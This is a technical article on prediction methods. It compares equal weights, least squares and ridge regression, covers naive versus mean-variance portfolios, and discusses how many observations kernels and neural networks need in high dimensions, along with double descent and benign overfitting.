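| Correlations with outcome (two predictors each) | Best weights | Variance lost by equal weights | Crossing point (n*) | Observations per predictor |
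|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.27 and 0.33 | 0.12 and 0.20 | 0.005 | 468 | 117 |
| 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.09 and 0.23 | 0.014 | 165 | 41 |
| 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.02 and 0.30 | 0.057 | 38 | 9 |

Dana and Dawes's rule of 100 observations per predictor is about right for the second row and far too strict for the last. The spread of the true weights alone can therefore produce a disagreement as large as theirs with Nelson, although Nelson attributes it only to the range of the parameters in general. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that equal weights can predict better than estimated ones when the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences in the predictors' importance.

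A small sample can't show which row applies. With 100 observations, a correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the sample correlations from the second row and the last would often look alike. This is why Nelson asks for prior knowledge. An analyst who has chosen several near-interchangeable measures of one thing, such as four tests of verbal ability, has some of that knowledge, while one who has collected every variable in a hospital record does not.

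Ayres also found that raising the correlation among the predictors from 0.3 to 0.5 increased regression's lead in the populations with unequal predictors. This seems to contradict Dawes, but Dawes holds the true weights fixed, and correlated predictors then make errors in the weights less important. Ayres holds the predictors' correlations with the outcome fixed, so more overlap among predictors makes the true weights more unequal. In the population where two predictors correlate 0.20 with the outcome and two correlate 0.40, the best weight for each of the weaker two falls from 0.02 to −0.08. Unit weights then give those predictors the wrong sign, even though each correlates positively with the outcome.

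### Where ridge regression falls

Ridge regression offers a range of choices between ordinary least squares and correlation weights. As its penalty grows, the weights on standardised predictors become nearly proportional to each predictor's separate correlation with the outcome. A heavily penalised ridge regression therefore ranks cases almost exactly as correlation weights do. Penalising differences between the weights would instead move them towards equal weights.

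*Prediction, Explanation, Multicollinearity, and Validity Concentration in Multiple Regression* (Morris and Lieberman, 2015) compared the methods in simulated populations with ten predictors and varying validity concentration. Correlated predictors share a few main directions of variation, called principal components. Validity is concentrated when those components also carry most of the information about the outcome. For example, concentration is high if ten school tests all reflect general ability, and general ability is what predicts later grades.

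The table gives the mean squared error for one set of strongly correlated predictors. The outcome has a variance of 1, of which 0.75 is noise.

| Validity concentration | Least squares, n = 40 | Ridge, n = 40 | Equal weights, n = 40 | Least squares, n = 100 | Ridge, n = 100 | Equal weights, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Middle | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
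| Highest | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With 40 observations, least squares predicts worse than the plain average. Its error is the same in every row because neither concentration nor correlation among the predictors affects it. Equal weights predict best when concentration is high, but they are the worst of the three at 100 observations when it is low. Ridge is never far from the best. Across all the populations, Morris and Lieberman found that ridge's squared error was at most about 3% higher than that of least squares and up to about 21% lower.

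However, the equal weights were partly fitted to the sample. A predictor received a weight only if its correlation with the outcome was significant at the 1% level, and the sample also determined the weight's sign. Weights fixed by an expert would avoid that source of error, so the comparison probably understates how much good prior knowledge can help with 40 observations.

On real data the gains are less regular. In *Microcomputer Selection of a Predictor Weighting Algorithm*, Morris tested the methods on 21 datasets of 16 to 293 cases, predicting each case from a model fitted to the rest. The correlation for ridge regression was within 2% of that for least squares on 16 datasets and at least 11% better on four. Equal weighting was about 10% better than least squares on one of those 16 datasets and appreciably worse on six. Morris did not select the datasets to be representative, so these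 counts are weak evidence of how often each result occurs in practice. But they suggest that ridge regression is a safer default than equal weights when the analyst has no strong reason to expect equal weights to work well.

### Equal weights in a portfolio

Investors face a harder version of the same problem. Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method chooses portfolio weights that maximise expected return minus a penalty for variance. To use it, an investor has to estimate each asset's mean return and the covariances between assets. The alternative, 1/N, splits the money equally among the N assets and requires no estimates.

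In *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested 14 portfolio models on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better than 1/N, which weights all N assets equally. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the mean return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. A 2006 draft of the paper, titled *1/N*, gives results for ten sectors of the American stock market. The plain mean-variance portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 on the data used to fit it but 0.08 on new months, compared with 0.19 for equal weighting.

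The draft also derives the number of months, M, that the mean-variance portfolio needs. If the covariances are known and only the means have to be estimated, the crossing point is

M* = N/(S² − S₀²),

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S₀ that of 1/N. As in the least-squares formula, the number of quantities to estimate is divided by the advantage of getting them right. For the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues set S at 0.15 and S₀ at 0.12. For 25 assets the formula gives 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,100 months. The full calculation, with estimated covariances, gives these figures:

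| Best portfolio's Sharpe ratio | 1/N's Sharpe ratio | Months needed, 25 assets | Months needed, 50 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | over 200 | about 600 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | over 1,600 | over 3,200 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | over 3,000 | over 6,000 |

In practice, investors usually fit such models to 60 or 120 months.

Errors in the estimated means cause most of the trouble, partly because means are hard to estimate. Suppose a stock index returns 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%. After ten years of monthly returns, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points for the estimated mean but only about 1.3 points for the estimated standard deviation. Reducing the standard error of the mean to one point would take 400 years of data. Daily returns would improve the estimate of the standard deviation further but would hardly help with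 the mean, because the estimated mean depends on the total change over the period.

The optimisation then magnifies the error. DeMiguel and colleagues imagine two assets with a correlation of 0.99, each with a mean return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%. The right weights are 50% each. If the investor estimates the first mean at 9%, the weights are in the ratio 9 − 0.99 × 8 to 8 − 0.99 × 9, or 1.08 to −0.91. Scaled to add up to 100%, they become 635% and −535%. The method treats the assets as near-perfect substitutes, so it sells a large amount of the second short to buy more of the first. A one-point gap between the estimated means would be ordinary after ten years of data.

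Ignoring mean returns removes most of the instability. On a dataset of international stock indexes, the mean-variance portfolio's weight on the world index sometimes exceeded 100,000%. In a portfolio chosen only to minimise variance, that weight stayed between −140% and 124%. Minimising variance while forbidding negative weights was among the most successful approaches, although it had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N on only one dataset.

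These better estimators are one reason to doubt that optimisation always needs 3,000 months of data. The published abstract applies that figure to the refined models too, but some of them needed less data in the draft's simulations. When DeMiguel and colleagues gave each asset a large risk of its own (a standard deviation of 75% a year instead of 20%), the minimum-variance portfolio without negative weights beat 1/N in every case except the one with 50 assets and 120 months of data. The plain mean-variance portfolio still needed far more than 360 months to beat 1/N with 25 assets, but 360 were enough with ten.

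The choice of datasets also matters. The assets in the study were sectors, industries, countries and other portfolios that were already well diversified, and equal weighting performs almost as well as the best weights among such assets. In the simulations with ten assets, raising the risk specific to each asset lowered the Sharpe ratio of 1/N from 0.136 to 0.084 and left that of the best portfolio unchanged at 0.148. The results for diversified portfolios therefore may not hold for individual shares. However, the first row of the table above probably overstates how well optimisation performs, because its 0.40 comes from a portfolio scored on its own training data.

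A window of 3,000 months is also 250 years, and the calculation assumes that the means and covariances stay the same throughout. In a model by Lin and colleagues, a nonlinear correction learned in one setting raises the squared error in another if less than half of it carries over. The same algebra applies to corrections to an equal-weight rule, so differences in weight that were real and precisely estimated in the old data can still make predictions worse in the new data.

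## How do the number of inputs and the shape of the target set the threshold?

The nonparametric rates given earlier apply when the number of inputs, d, stays fixed while the number of observations grows. Many datasets have hundreds of inputs and only a few hundred or a few thousand observations, so theorists have also studied what happens when both numbers grow together. They find that methods with a fixed measure of similarity between cases need about d² or d³ observations to learn even simple curved relationships. Neural networks that adapt to the target can sometimes learn these relationships from little more than d observations.

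### Kernels and random features

A neural network with one hidden layer predicts

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x),

where w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs and φ is a nonlinear function such as max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. Each φ(wᵢ·x) is called a feature. Ordinary training adjusts both the inner weights w and the outer weights a. A random-features model draws the inner weights at random, never changes them, and estimates only the outer weights, usually by ridge regression.

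A kernel K(x, x′) is a formula for the similarity between two cases. Kernel ridge regression predicts

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

so each training case counts more for new cases that resemble it, and a penalised least-squares fit gives the α's. The two methods are closely related. As the number of random features grows, the random-features model turns into kernel ridge regression, with K(x, x′) equal to the average of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′) over the random weights. Some very wide neural networks also behave like kernel methods, because their inner weights barely move during training.

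### Why a kernel predicts like a linear model when n is close to d

Let z be a weighted sum of inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature max(z, 0) then splits exactly into three parts:

max(z, 0) = 0.40 + z/2 + (|z|/2 − 0.40).

The first part is a constant, the second is linear, and the V-shaped remainder has mean 0 and no correlation with z. The linear part has variance 0.25 and the remainder 0.09, so the linear part accounts for 73% of the variance even though this feature bends sharply. For any φ and a normally distributed z, the constant is μ₀ = E[φ(z)], the slope is μ₁ = E[zφ(z)], and the variance of the remainder is μ₂² = E[φ(z)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

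Only the remainders can help the model fit a curve, and with many inputs they help very little. Two random directions among 100 inputs are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. A typical random feature therefore has a correlation of about 0.1 with a linear trend along a given direction, but only about 0.1², or 0.01, with a bend along that direction. As a rough guide, summing the squared correlations suggests that 100 features are enough to capture the trend but capture only about 1% of the bend. Capturing the whole bend would take around 10,000 features.

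Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved a much stronger result, known as Gaussian equivalence. Replacing every remainder with independent random noise of the same variance leaves the training error and the error on new cases unchanged in the limit where observations, inputs and features all grow in proportion. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a φ that is symmetric about the origin, which excludes max(z, 0). But in simulations with max(z, 0), 200 inputs and 600 observations, the real features and their noisy linear substitutes already gave very similar errors.

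Kernels have the same limitation for a similar reason. Many common kernels depend on the inputs through x·x′/d, which is close to zero for two different cases when d is large. Over such a narrow range, the kernel is almost linear. Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, proved that when n grows in proportion to d, kernel ridge regression gives the same prediction for a random new case as a linear ridge regression with a suitable penalty.

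For the kernel exp(x·x′/d) with 100 independent inputs of variance 1, their formula for that penalty gives 72. A case's similarity to itself is e, or about 2.72, whereas the straight line that fits the other similarities gives 2, and the difference of 0.72 is multiplied by the number of inputs. The kernel method therefore predicts new cases like a linear regression with a ridge penalty of 72, even when its own penalty is set to zero. If it beats ordinary least squares on a few hundred observations of this kind, the gain comes from the regularisation, and a tuned ridge regression would do as well.

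Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues also proved that linear ridge regression can be the best possible method in this range even when the truth is strongly nonlinear. This happens if the target is a random draw from the family of functions that the kernel describes, such as the output of an infinitely wide network with random weights. Such a target bends in so many directions that no method can learn the bends from a number of observations proportional to d. The result doesn't apply to targets that bend in only a few directions, where nonlinear models can do much better. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues interpret their theorems as a warning about the standard assumptions on the inputs, not as a case against kernels.

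### One polynomial degree at a time

As the number of observations grows, kernel methods learn the curved parts of a target in order of polynomial degree, lowest first. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) proved this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and kernels that treat all directions alike. With d inputs and n observations, where n is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can express. No other method based on such a kernel can do better.

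Counting terms gives some intuition for the threshold. A prediction from n training cases is a combination of n similarity functions, so it can match at most about n independent shapes. With d inputs, the number of polynomial terms of degree ℓ grows as d^ℓ. A kernel that treats all directions alike does not favour some of these terms over others, so it has to learn all of them or none.

This example uses 100 inputs and the outcome from the earlier quadratic example, where noise accounts for 0.65 of the variance, a linear trend for 0.30 and nonlinear signal for 0.05. Here, the nonlinear share is split into 0.03 for quadratic signal and 0.02 for cubic signal.

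| Part of the target learned | Polynomial terms up to that degree | Observations needed (order of magnitude) | Excess error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 101 | hundreds | 0.05 |
| Quadratic | 5,151 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| Cubic | 176,851 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The kernel method's error therefore falls in steps as the number of observations grows. It barely changes between a few hundred and several thousand observations, so an analyst who extrapolated from that range would wrongly conclude that the method had reached its limit.

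The orders of magnitude in the table leave out the noise, so they are not crossing points. The least-squares formula, n* ≈ (q − p)σ²/γ² − p, includes it. With 100 inputs, noise of σ² = 0.65 and a purely quadratic nonlinear signal of γ² = 0.05, the formula puts the crossing point for a quadratic model fitted without regularisation at about 65,500 observations (5,050 × 13 − 101).

These thresholds are just as high when the target depends on only one input. The cubic x₁³ − 3x₁ has no linear or quadratic part under these conditions, so by Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem a kernel method does no better than predicting the mean until n approaches d³. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021) show a similar failure in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*. They fitted 100 noiseless observations of a sine wave in one input and kept adding irrelevant inputs.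 The fitted curve flattened until it was nearly a straight line.

Gaussian equivalence also has to be modified at these larger sample sizes. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines random features with n close to d² and a target that curves along one direction. At this sample size the model learns the curve, so its predictions contain a squared term that normally distributed noise can't reproduce. The substitute model still gives the right squared error if the fit also minimises squared error, but it gives the wrong result for other training or test losses, such as the share of misclassified cases. Wen and colleagues correct this by keeping the squared term along the target's direction and replacing only the rest with noise.

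### Networks that find the relevant direction

A network whose inner weights change during training can learn which directions matter. Zhu, Davis and colleagues compared such networks with a kernel method in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025). They used d = 200 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. The target was x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ plus a little noise, so 197 of the inputs were irrelevant. The two methods had similar errors up to about 580 observations (d^1.2). From about 1,700 observations (d^1.4), the kernel method had a much larger error than the networks, and its error was still large at 40,000.

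The best linear model captures the first three terms of this target but misses the product. The theory predicts that the kernel method will also miss the product until n approaches d³, which is 8 million here. The networks overtook the linear model between 580 and 1,700 observations, and the kernel method would need thousands of times as many to start learning the product. Zhu and colleagues reported the lowest test error among many network settings at each sample size, which makes the networks look better, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

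Most theory about such networks concerns single-index targets, where the outcome depends on the inputs only through one hidden weighted sum:

y = g(z) + noise, with z = θ·x.

With normally distributed inputs, about d observations contain enough information to find the direction θ, but the number a practical method needs depends on the shape of g. The information exponent, k, is the degree of the first Hermite polynomial that correlates with g(z). These polynomials, which begin z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, are mutually uncorrelated when z is normal. If g(z) correlates with z, then k = 1. If it correlates with z² − 1 but not with z, then k = 2. If g(z) is itself z³ − 3z, it correlates with neither of the first two, so k = 3, and an analyst who checked for a linear or quadratic trend along the right direction would find none.

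The usual way to train a network is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Online gradient descent uses each observation for one step only. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, give a signal-to-noise argument for how many observations it needs. For 100 inputs and k = 3 it goes as follows:

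1. Random starting weights have a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.1, with the hidden direction.
2. The average gradient points along the hidden direction with a strength of about 0.1^(k−1), or 0.01.
3. The gradient from a single observation has a length of about √d, or 10, and nearly all of it is noise. Averaging n gradients reduces the noise to √(d/n).
4. The averaged gradient is more useful than a random direction only if its ratio of signal to noise exceeds 0.1. This requires n to be above d^(k−1), or 10,000.

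Learning is slowest at the start, when the weights are almost perpendicular to the correct direction. Once they roughly match it, the rest of the learning needs only about d observations.

Smoothed gradient descent averages the loss over nearby weights, which strengthens the early signal and lowers the number of observations needed to about d^(k/2), or 1,000 in this example. According to lower bounds, methods that use the outcomes only by averaging their products with functions of the inputs are unlikely to do much better.

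### Transforming the outcome

That limit does not apply if the method may transform the outcome first. For g(z) = z³ − 3z without noise, the outcome exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, and falls below −2 only when z is below −2. One can therefore estimate the hidden direction without gradient descent by discarding every observation with an outcome between −2 and 2, reversing the signs of the inputs where the outcome is negative, and averaging the inputs of the remaining observations. About 18 of 400 observations would remain, and with 100 inputs per observation, the average would have a cosine of about 0.7 with the hidden direction.

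The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that transforming the outcome can achieve. It is 1 for z³ − 3z, because the transformed outcome in the example has a linear trend in z. It is 2 for polynomials symmetric around zero, such as z² or z⁴ − 6z² + 3, because the outcome depends on the size of z but not its sign. Chen and colleagues give z²exp(−z²) as a function with a generative exponent of 4.

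Neural networks can transform outcomes without being programmed to. When gradient descent takes two steps on the same observation, the first changes the weights by an amount that depends on y, so the second gradient contains y², y³ and higher powers as well as y. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, show that this helps only if the learning rate, the size of the first step, is large enough. With a small learning rate, the higher powers are negligible and the required number of observations returns to d^(k−1). They obtain a similar effect without reusing data by giving the network's two layers different learning rates. The choice of learning rate can therefore greatly change the crossing point, even with the same data and network.

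Chen and colleagues train a two-layer network using transformed outcomes and deliberate perturbations of the weights. The network finds the direction with about d^(k*/2) observations, or about d if that is larger, where k* is the generative exponent. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the lower bound for statistical query algorithms, a broad class of efficient algorithms that use the data only through averages. In their simulations with z²exp(−z²), the number of observations needed grew roughly as d², the predicted rate for k* = 4.

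The table gives these rates for 100 inputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Target | Kernel method | Online descent | Smoothed descent | Chen and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| z²exp(−z²) | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The missing constants can be large. When the target is z³ − 3z, discarding the middle outcomes produces a transformed outcome that has a correlation of 0.51 with z, while cubing the outcome gives a correlation of only about 0.095. Finding the direction equally well from a simple average would take about 390 observations with discarding and about 11,000 with cubing, although both sample sizes are proportional to d.

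If the hidden sum uses only s of the inputs, with s much smaller than √d, a version of Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs even fewer observations, about s^(k*) up to logarithmic factors. With five relevant inputs and k* = 4, that is 625 instead of 10,000.

### Targets with several hidden directions

A multi-index target depends on a few hidden weighted sums instead of one. Simple parts of such a target can then help a network find the harder parts. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets built from four unknown inputs among d:

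- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁z₂z₃z₄

The targets z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄ both have degree 4, so a kernel method needs about d⁴ observations for either, where d is the number of inputs. A network trained by online descent can learn the first target in stages. It finds z₁ from the linear term, after which z₁z₂ looks like a linear trend in z₂, and so on. The second target has no simpler terms to learn first, so the network has to find all four inputs at once. Abbe and colleagues call the largest number of new inputs that a network must find in one stage the leap, which is 1 for the first target and 4 for the second. They conjecture that online descent needs about d^(leap − 1) observations, or about d if that is larger, and prove it for a restricted class of targets and training procedures. With 100 inputs, the conjecture gives about 100 observations for the first target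 and about a million for the second.

Real outcomes often have main effects as well as interactions, which affects the crossing point because an interaction is relatively easy to find when its inputs also have separate effects. A flexible method may miss an interaction between inputs that have no effect on their own unless the sample is very large.

Kernel methods can use the same shortcut if the analyst lets the kernel change. Zhu and colleagues fitted an ordinary kernel, measured how strongly its predictions responded to each input, stretched the inputs accordingly and fitted again on fresh data. With 200 inputs, the three relevant ones already stood out at about 24 observations, even though the first fit predicted poorly. The refitted kernel had clearly lower error than both the ordinary kernel and the neural networks. The staircase in n therefore doesn't apply to all kernel methods, because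 it depends on the kernel treating all directions alike.

In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the near-d result to a broad class of polynomial targets with several hidden directions. They trained the inner weights of a two-layer network first, then the outer weights. Each early step strengthens the hidden directions relative to noise, but also strengthens the dominant direction relative to the weaker ones. Stopping the inner-weight training too early therefore leaves noise, while continuing too long makes every feature point the same way. At the best stopping point, the number of observations needed grows only slightly faster than d.

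"Slightly faster" describes the limit of very large d. The proof guarantees success with

n = C·κ²·(log d)²·d^(1 + 2√(log κ/log d)),

where κ measures how much stronger the strongest hidden direction is than the weakest, and C is an unspecified constant. For κ = 2 and 100 inputs, this comes to about 300,000 times C, and even for a million inputs the exponent of d is still 1.45. The formula says how many observations are enough, not how many are necessary, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. They trained small networks on x₁² + ½x₂², suitably scaled, and recorded the smallest exponent at which n = d^exponent gave a low error. That exponent fell towards 1 as d increased.

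Their theory also requires a suitable loss function, because the loss determines how the network transforms the outcome at the start of training. For the sum of two fourth-degree Hermite polynomials, the network can get the quadratic information it needs from the Huber loss, which gives less weight to large errors, but not from squared error. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also assumes outcomes without noise and excludes some targets that a network can learn only in stages.

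### Noise raises some thresholds faster than others

In the least-squares formula, the crossing point is roughly proportional to the noise variance. Networks that learn features can be more sensitive to noise than that. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, studied single-index targets that are symmetric around zero, with outcomes

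y = √SNR · g(z) + noise of variance 1,

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. They define the noise sensitivity exponent as the smallest power of g(z) that correlates with z² − 1. It is 1 for z², which correlates with z² − 1 directly. For z⁴ − 6z² + 3 it is 2, because only the square of the function does.

To find the hidden direction when the signal is weak, the best known efficient algorithms need a number of observations proportional to d times 1/SNR raised to this exponent. If the SNR falls from 0.1 to 0.01, these algorithms need ten times as many observations for z² and a hundred times as many for z⁴ − 6z² + 3. In principle, a method with unlimited computing time needs a number proportional to d/SNR, whatever the exponent.

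This is because the algorithm has to raise the outcome to a power, explicitly or implicitly, to reveal the trend. Squaring a weak signal makes it weaker, while the noise stays large. The same problem arises without measurement noise if the target is a sum of many symmetric functions of different hidden directions, because the other directions act as noise when the algorithm searches for one of them. With M such functions, the number of observations needed grows as d·M for an exponent of 1 and as d·M² for an exponent of 2.

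Exponents above 2 seem to be rare. Defilippis and colleagues checked that every polynomial of degree below 20 has a noise sensitivity exponent of 1 or 2, though they constructed other functions with higher exponents. They also argue that generative exponents above 2 usually depend on a cancellation that a small change in the target destroys. The main exception is parity, where the outcome depends on whether an even or odd number of inputs have a certain value. For most targets, then, the number of observations a well-designed method needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. The other important factors are whether the target is symmetric and how much noise there is.

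### Real inputs are rarely spread evenly

Almost all of these results assume that the inputs are independent and normally distributed, or spread evenly over a sphere or the corners of a cube, and they describe limits as d goes to infinity. Hospital records, by contrast, contain yes-or-no variables, skewed measurements and groups of correlated inputs. Random forests and boosted trees split on one input at a time instead of treating all directions alike, so the staircase theorem doesn't apply to them.

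Correlation between inputs often makes the problem easier. Donhauser and colleagues show that for common kernels, the threshold depends on the effective dimension rather than on d, the number of inputs. The effective dimension is the total variance of the inputs divided by the largest variance along any single direction. One hundred independent inputs, each with a variance of 1, have an effective dimension of 100. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.3, the largest variance along one direction is 30.7, and the effective dimension drops to 100/30.7, or about 3.3. With an effective dimension of 10, the staircase's steps would come at about 100 and 1,000 observations, compared with 10,000 and 1 million for an effective dimension of 100.

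This calculation is only a rough guide, because Donhauser and colleagues prove a limit on what kernels can learn but don't guarantee that kernels reach it. Their limit covers general inputs and is looser than the one Ghorbani and colleagues prove for evenly spread inputs. When the number of observations n is close to the effective dimension, the looser limit rules out only polynomials above degree 4, while the stricter one rules out everything above degree 1.

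A low effective dimension also helps only if the target bends along the directions in which the inputs vary most. In the example with correlations of 0.3, a kernel method can learn a curve along the shared direction, such as overall severity of illness, from relatively few patients. But the other 99 directions each still have a variance of 0.7, so an outcome that depends on an interaction between two specific differences among the measurements is almost as hard to learn as it would be with 100 independent inputs.

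## Can a model with more parameters than observations win on a small sample?

A kernel method amounts to a linear regression on a huge or even infinite number of features, yet it can predict sensibly from a few hundred observations. In the least-squares formula, estimation error grows with the number of parameters, without limit as that number approaches the number of observations. But the number of parameters is a misleading guide once it exceeds the number of observations, because many different sets of weights then fit the data equally well and the result depends on which set the method selects.

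### Past the point of exact fit

With fewer parameters than observations (p < n), only one set of weights minimises the squared error. At p = n, that set reproduces every training outcome exactly. This exact fit usually requires large weights of opposite sign, and a slightly different sample would give very different predictions. With p > n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Minimum-norm interpolation picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Ridge regression converges to the same set as its penalty λ shrinks to zero, so statisticians also call the method ridgeless regression.

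*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) explains why the error can fall again after peaking near p = n. Each added feature allows more exact fits to the data, and the method uses the one with the smallest weights. Those weights therefore shrink towards zero without an explicit penalty, and the predictions vary less from sample to sample. This second fall in error is called double descent. *Ridgeless Regression with Random Features* (2022) reports that it was first observed in neural networks trained on handwritten digits, then in random features and decision trees.

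The second descent doesn't always lead to useful predictions. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, discuss the simplest case, in which all inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let c = p/n, and let s² be the variance of the predictable part of the outcome. The excess error of the ridgeless fit in large samples is then

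- σ²c/(1 − c) if c < 1
- s²(1 − 1/c) + σ²/(c − 1) if c > 1.

The term s²(1 − 1/c) appears because n observations determine the weights in only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm fit leaves the rest at zero. The table uses σ² = 1 and s² = 0.2, the values in Kelly and colleagues' illustrations. Every row has the same total signal, divided evenly among the inputs. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 0.2.

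| Parameters per observation (c) | Ridgeless fit | Ridge with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.148 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 0.168 |
| 1.1 | 10.02 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.184 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | 0.201 | just under 0.200 |

Here the ridgeless fit improves from 10.02 to 0.201 only because its predictions approach zero. By the second formula, it beats predicting zero only if the signal variance exceeds the noise variance and c is greater than s²/(s² − σ²). The best ridge penalty removes the peak, but with many weak inputs even the ridge fit hardly improves on predicting zero.

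Random features produce a similar peak, but *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) shows that both the bias and the variance of the predictions explode there. With ordinary inputs, only the variance explodes at p = n.

### When overfitting is benign

Overfitting is benign when a model reproduces the noise in its training data and still predicts new cases well. This requires very unequal inputs. Suppose there are 100 observations, one strong input with a variance of 1 that carries the whole signal, and 10,000 irrelevant inputs with a variance of 0.001 each. The minimum-norm fit then works roughly as follows:

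1. The fit relies mainly on the strong input, because a small weight on it explains a lot.
2. The weak inputs have a total variance of 10, which acts like a ridge penalty of 10 on the strong input. Its sum of squares over the sample is about 100, so its weight shrinks to 100/110, or 91%, of the least-squares value.
3. The weak inputs absorb the remaining noise through thousands of tiny weights.
4. In a new case, the weak inputs take a nearly unrelated pattern of values, so the memorised noise almost cancels out. It adds only about 1% of σ² to the error.

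If the 10,000 weak inputs were replaced by 200 with the same total variance, the memorised noise would add an error of about σ². The weak directions must therefore far outnumber the observations, and their total variance must stay small compared with the strong input's sum of squares. The signal also has to lie in the strong directions. Kelly and colleagues note that the best explicit penalty can then be zero, but their own theorems assume that the signal is divided evenly among the features, as in the table above.

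Benign overfitting is unlikely with stock returns because they are so noisy. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, notes that models rarely explain more than 5% of the variance in returns. Laguerre also cites theoretical work in which ridge regression on weak signals beats a forecast of zero only if the penalty stays well above zero.

### Effective degrees of freedom

For a penalised model, a better measure of complexity than p is the effective degrees of freedom, which measures how strongly the fitted values respond to the training outcomes. Its general definition is the sum of the covariances between each outcome and its fitted value, divided by σ². For ridge regression with an intercept, this equals

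1 + Σ vⱼ/(vⱼ + λ),

where vⱼ is the sum of squares of the centred inputs along their j-th principal component. A component with vⱼ much larger than λ counts as almost one parameter, and one with vⱼ much smaller than λ counts as almost none.

For example, a dataset might have 120 observations and 1,000 features, with sums of squares of 1,000 along five components, 10 along another 95, and zero along the rest. The model has 14.2 effective degrees of freedom with λ = 100 and 4.4 with λ = 1,000. As λ grows further, the effective degrees of freedom fall toward 1, for the intercept, and every prediction approaches the average training outcome.

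Effective degrees of freedom can't distinguish between models that fit the training data exactly. With an intercept, a ridgeless fit generally has n effective degrees of freedom whenever p is at least n, whether its error on new cases is enormous or small. It fits all the noise in the training data, but how much this harms predictions at new inputs depends on the size of the weights and on how the inputs vary.

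### Thousands of features, twelve months of data

In a 2024 *Journal of Finance* paper, Kelly and colleagues applied these ideas to the monthly return of the American stock market from 1926 to 2020. Their central theorem covers the case where the true relationship involves many features and the analyst observes only some of them. Each additional feature adds some signal but also more estimation error. They prove that, with the best ridge penalty, the expected accuracy and the expected Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) both rise with every feature added.

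The theorem assumes a stable relationship, a signal divided evenly among the features and the ideal penalty. It ranks models by size but doesn't guarantee that any of them will predict well. In Kelly and colleagues' illustration, the true model has ten features per observation and would explain 17% of the variance if known exactly. The largest model with the best penalty explains about 0.3%, by the formula behind the table above. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses this gap to derive a lower bound on true predictability from the performance of fitted models.

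For the empirical test, Kelly and colleagues started with 15 predictors, such as the dividend-price ratio, inflation and last month's return. They turned these into up to 12,000 random features, each the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum of the predictors. Every month they fitted a ridge regression to the previous 12, 60 or 120 months and took a position in the market proportional to the forecast. Such a strategy can be profitable even if its forecasts have a large squared error. For example, making every forecast ten times too large greatly increases the squared error but doesn't change the Sharpe ratio.

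The table shows the annual Sharpe ratios for the largest model and for two linear regressions on the 15 original predictors.

| Training window | Linear, no penalty | Linear, heavy penalty | Random features, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | −0.11 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 60 months | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
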